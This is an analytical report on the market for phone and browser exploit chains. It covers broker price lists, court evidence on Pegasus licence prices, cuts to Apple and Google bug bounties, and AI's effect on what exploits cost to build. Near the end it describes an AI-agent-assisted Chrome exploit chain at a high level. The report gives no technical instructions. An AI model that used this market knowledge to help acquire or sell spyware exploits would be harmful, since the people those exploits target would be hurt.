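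By 2019 Bekrar was similarly telling reporters that Google and Samsung had made full chains for Android very hard and time-consuming to develop, and zero-click chains even harder. Zerodium also raised its offer for zero-click attacks through WhatsApp and iMessage by 50 per cent, to $1.5 million, and Paganini attributes this increase to growing demand. CXOToday's *Zero-day Exploits Get Costlier* attributes Crowdfense's 2024 price increase to hardening, but does not attribute that explanation to Crowdfense.

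Operation Zero said that it had raised its offer to $20 million because of high demand and that the end user was a country outside NATO (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). Zelenyuk added that the price might be temporary and depended heavily on how many chains were available. Cyber Security News quotes him as saying that governments will sometimes pay as much as possible to get a product before anyone else.

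These explanations are plausible, but brokers also benefit from giving them. A company that sells phone exploits to governments wants its customers to believe that the exploits are scarce. A huge offer also brings publicity, and the broker pays nothing until somebody delivers a qualifying exploit chain.

### Why the lists cannot isolate AI's effect

AI is only one possible influence on these prices. Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement while models were improving, and this protection should have raised the price of an iPhone exploit chain. Demand for exploits also grows when more governments want spyware. Apple competes with brokers for the same researchers and has doubled its top reward for a zero-click chain to $2 million.

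New brokers can raise the highest offer to get attention, even when the cost of building a chain hasn't changed. Sanctions can raise or lower offers. A blacklisted broker may have to offer more because researchers who sell to it risk punishment, but if it closes, sellers have one fewer customer.

Even the direction of AI's effect on prices is uncertain. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects AI bug finding to favour defenders eventually, after a transition in 2026 and 2027 that will be difficult because patches reach users slowly. If phone makers remove bugs faster than attackers find new ones, AI will make exploit chains scarcer and push offers up, so a higher price could be a sign that AI is helping defenders.

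The lists also change too rarely to separate these influences. Four brokers made about eight notable changes in ten years, and several of those introduced a new product or broker. When Operation Zero advertised $20 million, Zelenyuk said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably offering more than their lists showed and hadn't updated them, according to SecurityWeek. He had an interest in making his own price look normal, but Crowdfense more than doubled its top iPhone offer the following year.

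A small example shows how a stable price can hide a large effect. Suppose that at a price of P million dollars, government agencies want to buy 12 − P chains a year and sellers are willing to supply P − 2. These numbers are invented. At $7 million, the agencies want five chains and the sellers supply five, so the price settles there. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of every chain by $2 million, or hardening raises it by the same amount:

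| What happens | Agencies want | Sellers supply | Price | Chains sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 12 − P | P − 2 | $7 million | 5 |
| AI cuts costs by $2 million | 12 − P | P | $6 million | 6 |
| Hardening adds $2 million | 12 − P | P − 4 | $8 million | 4 |
| Both | 12 − P | P − 2 | $7 million | 5 |
| AI cuts costs and demand grows | 14 − P | P | $7 million | 7 |

The price is $7 million both if AI changed nothing and if AI saved $2 million while hardening added $2 million. In the second case, a chain would have cost $8 million without AI, so AI saves each buyer $1 million, but nobody could tell this from the price. The number of chains sold wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is five in both. That number would help detect growing demand, as in the last row, but nobody publishes it.

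In the last two rows, AI increases supply but the price doesn't fall, which is the weakness in Vlcek's inference from rising offers. His top figure, $9 million, is also from 2024, so it can't reflect what 2026 models can do.

### Would a flood of cheap chains show up?

Those who think brokers' price lists are informative can reply that hardening is unlikely to cancel AI's effect exactly, especially if the effect is large. If dozens of new teams could build a zero-click chain for $500,000, no broker would need to offer $7 million, because some of the teams would accept less. Offers would then fall even if phones were getting harder to hack.

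There is a precedent for a broker lowering its prices when exploits are plentiful. In September 2019, Zerodium cut its offer for one-click iPhone attacks and said it was following market trends. According to CERT-EU, Bekrar said the large number of available iOS exploits was driving down the price of new ones. Zerodium had listed the same product at $1.5 million only eight months earlier, so a broker can cut its prices in response to a glut within a year.

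But the glut didn't spread to every product. Zerodium left its price for a zero-click iPhone chain unchanged and raised the one for zero-click attacks through iMessage. If AI produces many one-click chains, like the ones Calif has demonstrated, the price of zero-click chains may hardly move. A fall in the cost of finding bugs affects the price of a chain even less directly. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports that the AI models Xint tested couldn't find a critical bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in May 2026, but that finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a full one-click chain through Chrome, so a saving of that size on one bug makes no visible difference to the chain's price.

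By May 2026, Crowdfense's list showed no sign that exploits were flooding the market. However, Anthropic had described Mythos Preview only the month before, and Calif didn't show its attack on a current iPhone until October. A team that started using the new models in April would have needed time to build an exploit chain and find a buyer. The list is therefore better evidence about the effect of older models than about what the models released in 2026 can do.

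Crowdfense also has little reason to cut an "up to" price quickly. If it received ten good chains instead of two, it could reject the weaker ones, offer each seller less or insist on longer maintenance, all without changing its website. Prices for softer targets can help show whether AI affects the list at all. Models are good at finding bugs in web software, but in April 2026 Crowdfense still offered $500,000 for remote code execution in WordPress. Zerodium had offered $100,000 for that in January 2019, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*. Either Crowdfense is slow to update its list, or the WordPress bugs it wants are still rare.

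Zero-day adverts on criminal forums give some support to the second explanation. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study of these adverts by the Russian security company BI.ZONE. From January to October 2026, 15 per cent of the adverts concerned WordPress, but nearly all of those were for bugs in third-party plugins, and only one seller mentioned a bug in WordPress itself. Plenty of plugin bugs could be for sale while a bug that works on every WordPress site stays expensive.

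The same study contains no sign of cheap phone chains, and none of its examples was an iPhone or Android chain. Microsoft products accounted for 32 per cent of the adverts, Fortinet's security products and Linux for 7 per cent each, Google services for 5 per cent and macOS for 2 per cent. The rest covered a wide range of other products. If there were more phone chains than governments could buy, some would probably have reached the forums. But someone with a working chain can earn more from a broker or a spyware vendor, so the forums would be among the last places where a surplus appeared.

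At Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026, however, exploits for the Pixel 10 earned researchers $560,000 of the roughly $1.2 million in prizes (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). TrendAI, which runs the contest, says the prize for a full phone chain was $250,000 in 2023. If the maximum was similar in 2026, at least three entries must have succeeded, so several teams may be able to hack a current Android phone, with or without AI.

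They may not have had something Crowdfense would buy for $5 million. TrendAI calculates that brokers offer 20 to 40 times as much as the contest for a phone exploit chain, but brokers and the contest are paying for different things. A contest entry has to work on only one known phone, and it doesn't need the reliability and upkeep that a broker's customer does. Some contestants also prefer to have the bugs fixed, whatever a broker might pay.

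Together, these signs make it unlikely that many more high-quality zero-click chains had reached the brokers by spring 2026. They don't rule out a large fall in build costs for the few teams that already sell chains, because those teams would have little reason to accept a much lower price unless new competitors appeared.

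## What chains and spyware licences have sold for

No known court record or leaked document gives the price of a complete zero-click phone chain sold on its own. The documented payments were for parts of chains, tools for unlocking a phone the buyer already had, or spyware licences that included a chain among other things. All were made before the 2026 models were released, so they can't show whether AI has lowered prices. They show what sellers received, which was sometimes close to the list price for a similar product, and give some idea of how much of a spyware customer's money pays for exploits.

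| Evidence, strongest first | What the buyer got | Sum | Terms | List price of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | Eight exploit components, from 2022 | $1.3 million received, up to $4 million promised | Broker free to resell; support included | Up to $200,000 in 2022; up to $20 million for a phone chain from September 2023 |
| Sworn testimony | Pegasus for 15 phones at once in Europe, 2018–20 | About $7 million | Leased, shared | $2–2.5 million for a zero-click chain in 2019 |
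| Expert evidence in a lawsuit | Pegasus with attacks through WhatsApp | Up to $6.8 million a year | Leased, shared | $1–1.5 million for a zero-click WhatsApp exploit in 2019 |
| Leaked emails | Adobe Reader exploit, 2014–15 | $80,500 | Exclusive | $80,000 |
| Leaked emails | Windows privilege escalation, 2014 | $95,000 | Exclusive | $50,000 |
| Leaked emails | Three Flash exploits, 2013–15 | $39,000–45,000 each | Shared | $80,000 |
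| Press reports | Tool to unlock an iPhone 5C, 2016 | $900,000 | Unclear | $500,000 for a remote iPhone attack |
| Press reports | iPhone exploit, 2012 | $250,000 | Broker kept 15 per cent | $100,000–250,000 |

### Eight exploit components for $1.3 million

Peter Williams was a senior executive at Trenchant, an exploit business. The American defence contractor L3Harris formed Trenchant from two Australian firms, one of them Dowd's Azimuth Security. Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026) identifies the broker as Operation Zero.

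The Department of Justice says his contracts were worth up to $4 million, but he received $1.3 million. He was to be paid at the sale and then periodically for support, so some of the $2.7 million he didn't receive may have been for support he never gave.

The $1.3 million is an average of $162,500 per component. *Confirmed Historical Prices* compares this average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and concludes that the broker advertised 124 times what it paid. But a component is only part of a chain, and the offer dates from September 2023, whereas Williams signed his first contract in April 2022, for about $240,000, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced to 7 Years in Prison*. *Confirmed Historical Prices* puts Operation Zero's maximum list price at that time at $200,000, about $40,000 less than the contract. This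 comparison is still rough, because the Department of Justice does not say which products the components attacked.

The price of stolen goods is also a poor guide to what they cost to build. Williams had not paid to develop the components and could profit at almost any price, while the broker was dealing with a stranger who called himself John Taylor. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, or about $4.4 million per component. This figure is a loss rather than a sale price, but it suggests that the components were worth far more to a company that could sell them openly to several governments.

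### What NSO charged for Pegasus

WhatsApp's lawsuit over the 2019 attacks forced NSO's executives to discuss prices under oath. Meta's *Designation List Report* (2025) is a transcript of testimony by Sarit Bizinsky Gil, who runs NSO's business operations. She said the standard European price for monitoring 15 targets at a time was around $7 million in 2018–2020. That price covered only "triggered" attacks, which presumably needed the target to do something. "Covert" attacks, apparently the zero-click ones, cost another $1 million to $1.5 million, and using Pegasus outside the customer's own country added perhaps $1 million to $2 million. Gil was recalling a price list from memory, and she thought some customers might have paid more.

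On these figures, a customer paid only 14 to 21 per cent extra for zero-click attacks. NSO could spread the cost of building them over many customers, so the small premium doesn't mean they were cheap to build. Press reports of the $7 million tend to leave out the "triggered only" condition. The Jerusalem Post, for example, describes it as the standard price for hacking 15 devices at a time, so readers could easily mistake it for the price of zero-click access.

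A damages expert in the case gave a slightly different figure, saying customers paid up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence that included the WhatsApp attacks, according to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the CIA and FBI together paid NSO $7.6 million, but this covered both a purchase by Djibouti that the CIA funded and a copy for the FBI to test.

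An NSO price list that leaked in 2016 had much lower prices. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, NSO charged $500,000 for installation, $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones and $150,000 for ten more, a total of $1.3 million for 20 phones. The compilation says Pegasus prices have barely changed since, but Gil's testimony contradicts this. Either NSO raised its European prices more than fivefold within a few years, or the two lists counted targets differently.

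### Exclusive and shared sales

The best evidence on the price of exclusivity comes from Hacking Team's leaked emails, which Tsyrklevich studied, although the deals were for exploits in computer software, not phones. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists three Flash exploits that Hacking Team bought for $39,000 to $45,000 each, on terms that let the seller resell them. Zerodium's November 2015 list offered $80,000, roughly twice as much, for an exclusive Flash exploit that also escaped the sandbox.

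Hacking Team paid $80,500 for an exclusive Adobe Reader exploit, almost exactly Zerodium's price, and $95,000 for an exclusive Windows privilege escalation exploit, nearly double Zerodium's. Both prices are above the range given by the compilation's rule that brokers pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum. However, Hacking Team bought both exploits from brokers, so the researchers who developed them probably received less.

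The evidence for iPhones is weaker. In 2012 a broker known as the Grugq arranged the sale of an iOS exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000, according to the compilation. This matches the top of the price range Forbes published for iOS exploits that year, but both figures come from the same article. In 2016 the FBI paid Azimuth $900,000 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C. Zerodium was then offering $500,000 for a remote iPhone attack, which is usually harder than attacking a phone the buyer already has. The FBI urgently wanted to open one particular phone, so the $900,000 may reflect the value of that access more than the cost of building the tool.

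### The Magnet lawsuit

The most recent dispute over an iPhone exploit did not reveal a price. In July 2026, Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company that sells police forces tools for getting data out of iPhones, sued its former contractor Mario Del Gaudio and his new firm, Paradigm Shift. The firm had published a vulnerability in Apple's A12 and A13 chips. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports that Magnet alleges Del Gaudio worked on the same flaw for months while at the company. Paradigm Shift later removed its post, according to MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026).

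The exploit attacks the phone through its USB port, according to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade secrets*, so it would be no use for a zero-click attack. The flaw is in the boot ROM, the code built into the chip that runs first when a phone starts, so Apple can fix it only in new chips. Magnet told the court that the disclosure made the flaw less valuable to its customers because Apple might now be able to fix it, but the greater threat to Magnet is probably that rivals can now offer the same access.

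*Confirmed Historical Prices* lists GrayKey, an iPhone unlocking device now sold by Magnet, at $15,000 in 2018 for 300 unlocks, or $50 each. At that price, a vendor can recover the cost of an expensive exploit only by selling it to many customers, and Magnet says it has more than 6,000. Spyware vendors have far fewer customers and more reason to limit use, since every remote attack risks exposing the exploit chain.

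### The $17,000 iPhone chain

In April 2026 a seller advertised an iPhone chain on the dark web for $17,000, or $900 to $3,000 for a buyer willing to share it. The seller claimed that the chain worked on iOS 26.4.1, succeeded 95 per cent of the time and gave access to photos, messages and stored passwords, according to *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026), a summary by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. That month Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for an iPhone chain, about 412 times the $17,000 asking price.

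An asking price from an unknown seller does not show that prices have collapsed. The claims all come from the seller, and the summary contains no record of a completed sale or independent test. The advert lists both iMessage and Safari, but the chain's first stage attacks the engine that runs code from web pages, so even if the chain is genuine, the victim might have to tap a link. The seller claims the chain works on phones with Apple's A19 chip and bypasses two older Apple protections, but Memory Integrity Enforcement, which those phones also have, does not appear in the summary.

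The low price is a reason to doubt the seller, since a broker or Apple's bounty programme would pay far more for a working chain. The seller may have nothing, or may be repackaging the leaked Coruna or DarkSword exploits for buyers who can't tell them from a new chain.

An unverified chain can also be priced low while working chains remain expensive. If a buyer would pay $7 million for a working chain but gives this one a 1 in 400 chance of being genuine, it is worth $7 million ÷ 400, or $17,500, to them. Cheap offers like this also predate today's AI. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that in 2015 a dark-web market listed a tool for getting into iCloud accounts at the same $17,000 and an Android exploit at $8,000. Repeated sales of tested chains at around $17,000 would be much stronger evidence of a collapse in prices.

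### How a chain becomes a service

A spyware customer buys the ability to monitor phones, and the vendor decides which exploits to use. In testimony published by Meta, NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, said Pegasus had never let customers choose between zero-click installation methods, or vectors, because they "don't care which vector they use". According to The Record, a former employee of an NSO affiliate said customers only had to enter the phone's number and press "Install".

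Ramon Eshkar, an NSO vice president, described the work behind that simplicity in another transcript from Meta. Before an installation, staff told the customer how much space, cooling and electricity the servers would need, then visited the site to check. They set up the servers, tested them and connected them to NSO's operations centre. A separate department bought services and created WhatsApp accounts anonymously, so that nobody could easily trace an attack to the customer. The licence fee has to cover all this work as well as the spyware, the exploits and customer support.

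The price of a spyware licence also has to cover replacing methods that stop working. In December 2018 an NSO employee warned colleagues that a change to WhatsApp's servers was causing all installations through a method called Hummingbird to fail. Eshkar recalled that NSO's engineers got Hummingbird working again at least once. In May 2019 another WhatsApp update disabled it, and Eshkar told staff to remove it from customers' systems because further attempts would fail and leave traces. He also asked them to work out how the loss would affect expected deals while NSO prepared a "next solution".

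One method can serve many customers. CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* cites a lawsuit document, based partly on NSO's data, showing that attacks through WhatsApp brought NSO $61.71 million between the second quarters of 2018 and 2020. That is 41 times the $1.5 million Zerodium was offering for a zero-click WhatsApp exploit in late 2019. CTech attributes the money to a single vulnerability, but Eshkar's testimony shows that NSO had to rework its WhatsApp attacks during this period. NSO says Meta took the information out of context.

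### What a cheaper chain does to the licence price

Suppose a vendor charges $7 million for a licence that costs it $4.5 million to provide. A third of that cost, $1.5 million, is the customer's share of the exploit chain, and the other $3 million pays for everything else. All these figures except the price are invented. If AI halves the cost of the chain, the vendor saves $750,000 per customer, and the price depends on what it does with the saving:

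| | Cost | Profit | Licence price | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $4.5 million | $2.5 million | $7 million | |
| Vendor keeps the saving | $3.75 million | $3.25 million | $7 million | None |
| Vendor passes on the whole saving | $3.75 million | $2.5 million | $6.25 million | −11% |
| Vendor keeps its profit margin at 36% | $3.75 million | $2.08 million | $5.83 million | −17% |

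A free chain would save the vendor only $1.5 million per customer. If the vendor passed on the full saving, the licence price would fall by 21 per cent, from $7 million to $5.5 million.

The lawsuit gives a rough check on the assumption that the chain is a third of the cost. CTech reports that NSO made a profit of between $21.31 million and $40.24 million from the WhatsApp attacks, depending on how research and development is counted. The lower estimate implies total costs of $40.4 million. Research made up at least $18.93 million of that, the difference between the two estimates, or 47 per cent. Halving that $18.93 million would have saved NSO about $9.5 million. If NSO had passed on the whole saving, its prices would have fallen by 15 per cent, and a $6.8 million licence would have sold for about $5.8 million. Some of the research spending may have gone on other parts of Pegasus, where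 AI might not have cut costs as much.

A customer that insists on exclusivity has much more to gain from a cheaper chain. In the example, five customers each cover $1.5 million of the chain's cost, which totals $7.5 million. An agency that wanted the chain exclusively would have to cover all of that plus the other $3 million. Halving the chain's cost would cut the cost of serving this agency from $10.5 million to $6.75 million, or by 36 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a customer that shares.

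### Whether savings reach customers

More competition could lower prices. Shohat testified in August 2024 that the value of NSO's zero-click methods depended partly on what its competitors could do. He knew of no rival that could offer zero-click attacks on a broad range of Android phones in 2018 and 2019, but believed that some could by 2024. If customers don't care which method a vendor uses, a newcomer can compete with any chain that reliably gets into the same phones. AI could therefore help rivals compete even if they find completely different bugs from the ones NSO uses.

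Staff who change jobs can also spread scarce skills. Magnet's accusation against Del Gaudio is unproven, but exploit developers can take general experience to a new employer without stealing code. AI might help a few of them do work that used to require a larger team. New vendors could then undercut NSO and still make money, particularly since NSO's estimated profit on the WhatsApp attacks was 35 to 65 per cent of revenue.

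But there is no clear sign that the rivals Shohat mentioned have brought prices down. Intellexa's leaked proposal asked €8 million for one-click attacks on ten phones at a time, or €800,000 per phone. NSO's $7 million for 15 phones comes to about $467,000 each. The comparison is imperfect because Intellexa's figure is an asking price and the contracts may have differed in other ways. *Confirmed Historical Prices* dates Intellexa's proposal to about 2021 or 2022, too early for AI to have had much effect on its price.

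The need for trust limits competition because a government can't easily check what an unknown seller has done with an exploit. Operation Zero resold Williams's tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to Decipher, which cites the US Treasury. Zero Day reports that Williams learned another broker, in South Korea, was using code he had sold. Many agencies would therefore rather pay more for an established supplier than buy from a new one, however good the new supplier's chain appears in a test.

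Secrecy also makes it hard for customers to bargain. Mexico's government disclosed 31 Pegasus contracts worth $61 million in total, and *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists one of them at $32 million, so the other 30 averaged less than $1 million. The contracts may have covered very different numbers of phones, but an agency that sees only its own offer can't tell whether it is paying too much. Resellers can also keep savings instead of passing them on to customers. In 2015 one agreed to buy Pegasus from NSO for $5.5 million and sell it to a Ghanaian agency for $8 million, a markup of 45 per cent.

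Export rules and legal risk add costs that AI doesn't reduce, and a newcomer has to consider them before it sells its first licence. After the US government blacklisted NSO in 2021, American companies needed a licence to supply it with technology, and NSO defaulted on $500 million of debt, according to The Record. NSO has also spent millions on lawsuits. In 2025 a jury ordered it to pay WhatsApp about $168 million in damages. *Confirmed Historical Prices* says a judge later cut the punitive damages, which made up nearly all of the award, to $4 million. NSO has appealed, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

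These barriers will probably let established vendors keep most of any saving for now. Agencies that buy exclusive chains and can test them in their own laboratories are best placed to get a share, because they pay more of the build cost and can judge a new supplier's work themselves. Other customers may get better terms before they get lower prices. For example, a vendor facing a new rival could drop a $1 million surcharge for zero-click attacks and still advertise the licence at $7 million.

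## What Apple and Google pay for reports

Researchers who find a way into a phone can report it to Apple or Google instead of selling it, and both companies publish what they pay. As AI-assisted reports multiplied, both raised their top awards for hacking a phone and cut their awards for many single bugs. These changes fit Vlcek's argument that AI makes shallow bugs cheap and leaves rare ones valuable, but they support the claim about shallow bugs much better than the claim about rare ones. In August 2026, a researcher directing AI agents built a full exploit chain against the Chrome browser in six days. Google paid $250,000 for it, the maximum it had offered since 2024.

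| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Apple | Top award for a zero-click iPhone chain rises from $1 million to $2 million |
| December 2025 | Apple | Award for a full bypass of the Mac's privacy controls falls from $30,500 to $5,000 |
| Spring 2026 | Google | Top Pixel award rises from $1 million to $1.5 million; many Chrome awards fall |
| June 2026 | Apple | Each researcher may have only a limited number of reports open |
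| 1 October 2026 | Google | Open-source programme stops taking reports of product vulnerabilities |
| 13 October 2026 | Google | Base award for a Chrome memory bug rises from $500 to $2,000 |

### Apple's higher awards for chains

Apple's $2 million reward is for a remote attack that needs no action by the phone's owner. Under its guidelines, Apple may add 100 per cent for bypassing Lockdown Mode and 50 per cent for bugs in newly added beta code. It puts the maximum at more than $5 million. The researcher has to submit the whole exploit chain in one report, with source code, and the chain has to work on the latest phones and software. Parts of a chain reported separately earn much less.

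Some other awards rose faster. The maximum for a one-click chain went from $250,000 to $1 million, so a zero-click chain now earns twice as much as a one-click chain, down from four times as much. Apple probably set these awards by how dangerous the exploits are. It wrote that its top rewards go to exploits resembling real spyware attacks, and that spyware vendors still rely heavily on one-click attacks through the browser. Pricing by scarcity alone would imply that one-click chains had become harder to build relative to zero-click chains.

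Apple attributed the increase to its own defences, such as Memory Integrity Enforcement, which had made exploits harder and slower to develop. It also said it wanted researchers to keep working on the most exposed parts of its systems. It did not give AI as a reason. Apple wrote that spyware vendors' exploit chains cost millions of dollars to develop. If so, even $2 million may not cover the cost of one. But Apple gave no breakdown, and it benefits when iPhones seem expensive to attack.

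### Lower Mac awards and a limit on reports

Two months later Csaba Fitzl, a Mac security researcher at the company Iru, noticed that Apple had cut several Mac awards, including the one for fully bypassing the privacy controls that govern what an app may access. The award for bypassing a single control fell from between $5,000 and $10,000 to $1,000, and the award for escaping a Mac app's sandbox fell by half to $5,000. Fitzl warned that fewer people would study the Mac and that those who found an exploit would be more likely to sell it.

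9to5Mac's *Apple’s baffling bug bounty changes finally make sense* argues that Apple was preparing for a wave of AI-generated reports. The Mac bugs whose awards fell are the kind that AI tools find in large numbers, and someone at Apple has to read every report. The October announcement that doubled the top award also introduced Target Flags, which are markers inside the operating system. An exploit can capture a flag to prove how much control it has gained, and Apple can check the captured flag automatically.

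This explanation is plausible, but 9to5Mac inferred it afterwards from the order of events. The cuts came about four months before Anthropic described Mythos Preview, so Apple can't have been responding to the abilities of the strongest 2026 models. At most, it was responding to early signs of the problem or anticipating it.

The limit on open reports is more clearly connected to AI. A researcher who reaches it has to wait 30 days before filing again, unless Apple grants a higher quota. Apple told the Financial Times that AI-generated submissions were growing across the industry. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* describes the case of Bynario, a seven-person security team that reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026 the team used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, and the limit at first blocked the five it tried to report. One of Bynario's exploits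 gave full control of a Mac and might have sold for up to $200,000 on the black market.

Apple can also stop processing reports for 180 days from a researcher who repeatedly submits unverified findings from AI tools. During that time, it will still review a report that captures the right Target Flag. Apple is therefore screening for proof, whether or not AI helped produce it.

### Google's cuts and its reasons

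Google's $1.5 million award is for an attack that takes over the Titan M2, a separate security chip in Pixel phones, and survives a restart. If the attack doesn't survive a restart, the maximum is $750,000, up from $500,000. Spyware vendors rarely need to control that chip, because controlling the kernel is enough. Under its January 2025 rules, Google offered up to $250,000 for taking over the kernel, and an exploit chain like Project Zero's against the Pixel 9 would probably have fallen into that category.

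Google already offered the same $1.5m maximum in 2019, according to Security Affairs' *Google will pay up to $1.5m for full chain RCE for Android*. That figure probably included a 50 per cent bonus for attacks on preview versions of Android.

The Chrome cuts were larger. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google set the base award for a memory bug at $500, with more for bugs that are easier to reach or exploit. It also reports that researchers found some awards had fallen to a tenth of their former level. Google dropped its bonuses for exploits that control only the process that displays web pages, but kept the $250,000 maximum for a full chain.

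Google's reasons for the changes are the best evidence that AI has made some bugs cheaper. It said it was prioritizing categories that "remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find", according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. Google's *Stronger with every update* (July 2026) explains the Chrome changes further. By March, the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, and Google wanted outside researchers to concentrate on bugs that its own AI tools were not already finding. Those tools had helped it fix 1,072 security bugs in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined.

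Payments for individual bugs show how far the price fell. A use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, can be one of the most serious flaws in a browser. Google paid $43,000 for a critical one in 2025, SecurityWeek reported. It paid $25,000 for another reported in March 2026, before the cuts. It paid $2,500 for a third reported in August, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026). Google rated all three critical, though they may not have been equally easy to exploit.

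Google also learns of some serious bugs without paying a reward, including all six critical bugs listed in its notes for Chrome 156, released in October. Its own staff found one. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported four, one of them with Claude's help, and OpenAI's Codex Security reported the remaining one. AI companies have their own reasons to find such bugs, including publicity, so Google has less need to pay other people for them.

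### The cost of reading reports

A company may also cut its bounties because it has too many reports to read. Google's staff used to spend between five and 30 minutes or more assessing each Chrome report. At curl, a widely used open-source program, the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent by 2025, according to TechSpot.

| Share of reports that are valid | Reports read per valid bug | Staff time | Cost |
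|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 6.7 | 3.3 hours | $330 |
| 5 per cent | 20 | 10 hours | $1,000 |

The cost of identifying each real bug triples to $1,000, twice Google's $500 base award, although real bugs are no easier to find than before. A company in this position might cut its awards to discourage careless reports, even if good bugs had not become cheaper.

Google paid about $3.7 million for Chrome bugs in 2025. If it now receives a year's worth of reports every three months and rewards the same share of them, it would pay almost $15 million a year at the old rates. Google expected its total bounty spending to rise in 2026 even after the cuts, so it was probably paying less per bug for many more bugs.

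Google's open-source programme offers the clearest sign that reading reports is a problem in itself. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Google's decision to stop taking reports of product vulnerabilities from 1 October. Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. In March it had complained that some reports described made-up ways to trigger a bug, and that others described real mistakes in code no attacker could reach. Google still accepts reports about attacks on its software supply chain and plans to give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

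Google now pays nothing through this programme for product bugs in its open-source software, however serious. Some of those bugs must still be valuable, so a bounty can fall to zero for reasons that have little to do with how hard the bugs are to find.

### What the companies have paid

Maximum awards are a poor guide to what researchers earn. Apple said in October 2025 that it had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, or about $44,000 each on average. Several reports had earned $500,000 each. Apple had probably never paid $1 million for a report, since it would have had good reason to mention that in an announcement meant to attract researchers. No one is publicly known to have received the new $2 million award.

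Google's awards are also far below its maximum. It paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, over 40 per cent more than in 2024, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. ThreatCluster's *Google's $17.1 Million Bug Bounty in 2025 Highlights Security Research Value* reports that about $2.9 million of that went to people who found bugs in Android and Google devices. The largest award of the year was $250,000, so nobody can have earned the $1 million then on offer for a Pixel.

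That $250,000 was for a Chrome bug. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that the exploit escaped the browser's sandbox in 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. A broker would probably have wanted a more reliable exploit.

Google has paid more for a phone exploit chain at least once. In 2022 it awarded a record $605,000 for one on Android, though that chain isn't known to have been zero-click. Vumetric's *Google triples rewards for Chrome sandbox escape chain exploits* (2023) also gives this figure.

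Contests pay prizes for exploits that worked in front of judges, so the $560,000 that researchers won for Pixel 10 exploits at Pwn2Own in October 2026 is better evidence of what people can do than a maximum bounty nobody has claimed. But the organisers set the prizes in advance, just as Apple and Google set their bounties.

Because Apple's award is fixed, the number of teams that collect it is better evidence of build costs than its size. If AI made zero-click chains cheap to build, several teams should be able to collect the $2 million within months, and Apple would have to pay them all or lower the award. Apple doesn't publish how many awards it makes in each category, but if several $2 million payments in one year became public, they would be among the clearest signs that build costs had fallen.

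### A Chrome chain in six days

The main evidence that full chains are no longer scarce comes from XBOW, which makes an automated hacking system. Between 2 and 7 August 2026, its researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt used AI agents to build a chain of three bugs that runs an attacker's code on a Windows computer when its user opens a web page. The agents, which ran on the publicly released OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploit. People chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which pieces to join.

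Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, estimates that before language models a team of four needed six to nine months for such a chain. The six days cost about $40,000 in AI charges, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Assuming again that one researcher costs $8,000 a week, the comparison looks like this:

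| | Labour | AI charges | Total | Google's award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of four, six to nine months | $832,000 to $1.25 million | None | $832,000 to $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| XBOW, six days | About $8,000 | About $40,000 | About $48,000 | $250,000 |

By this estimate, the award used to cover less than a third of the cost of a chain and is now five times the cost. XBOW sells automated hacking, so it benefits from a dramatic comparison, and the $48,000 leaves out a lot. The company set itself the challenge in January and took two months to build its first full chain. The later one drew on what it had learned. Google also already knew about one of the bugs in an earlier version of the chain, and XBOW could replace it only because it had spare bugs ready.

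A phone would be harder to exploit. Chrome's source code is public, and the last step of this chain attacked a part of the browser that runs outside the sandbox on Windows. To control a phone, an attacker also has to get through its kernel defences, and a zero-click attacker has no web page to work from. Still, full Chrome chains were supposed to remain scarce. Google had kept its award for them high while cutting the awards for single bugs, and within about four months of the new rules an expert using a public model had built a chain that earned it.

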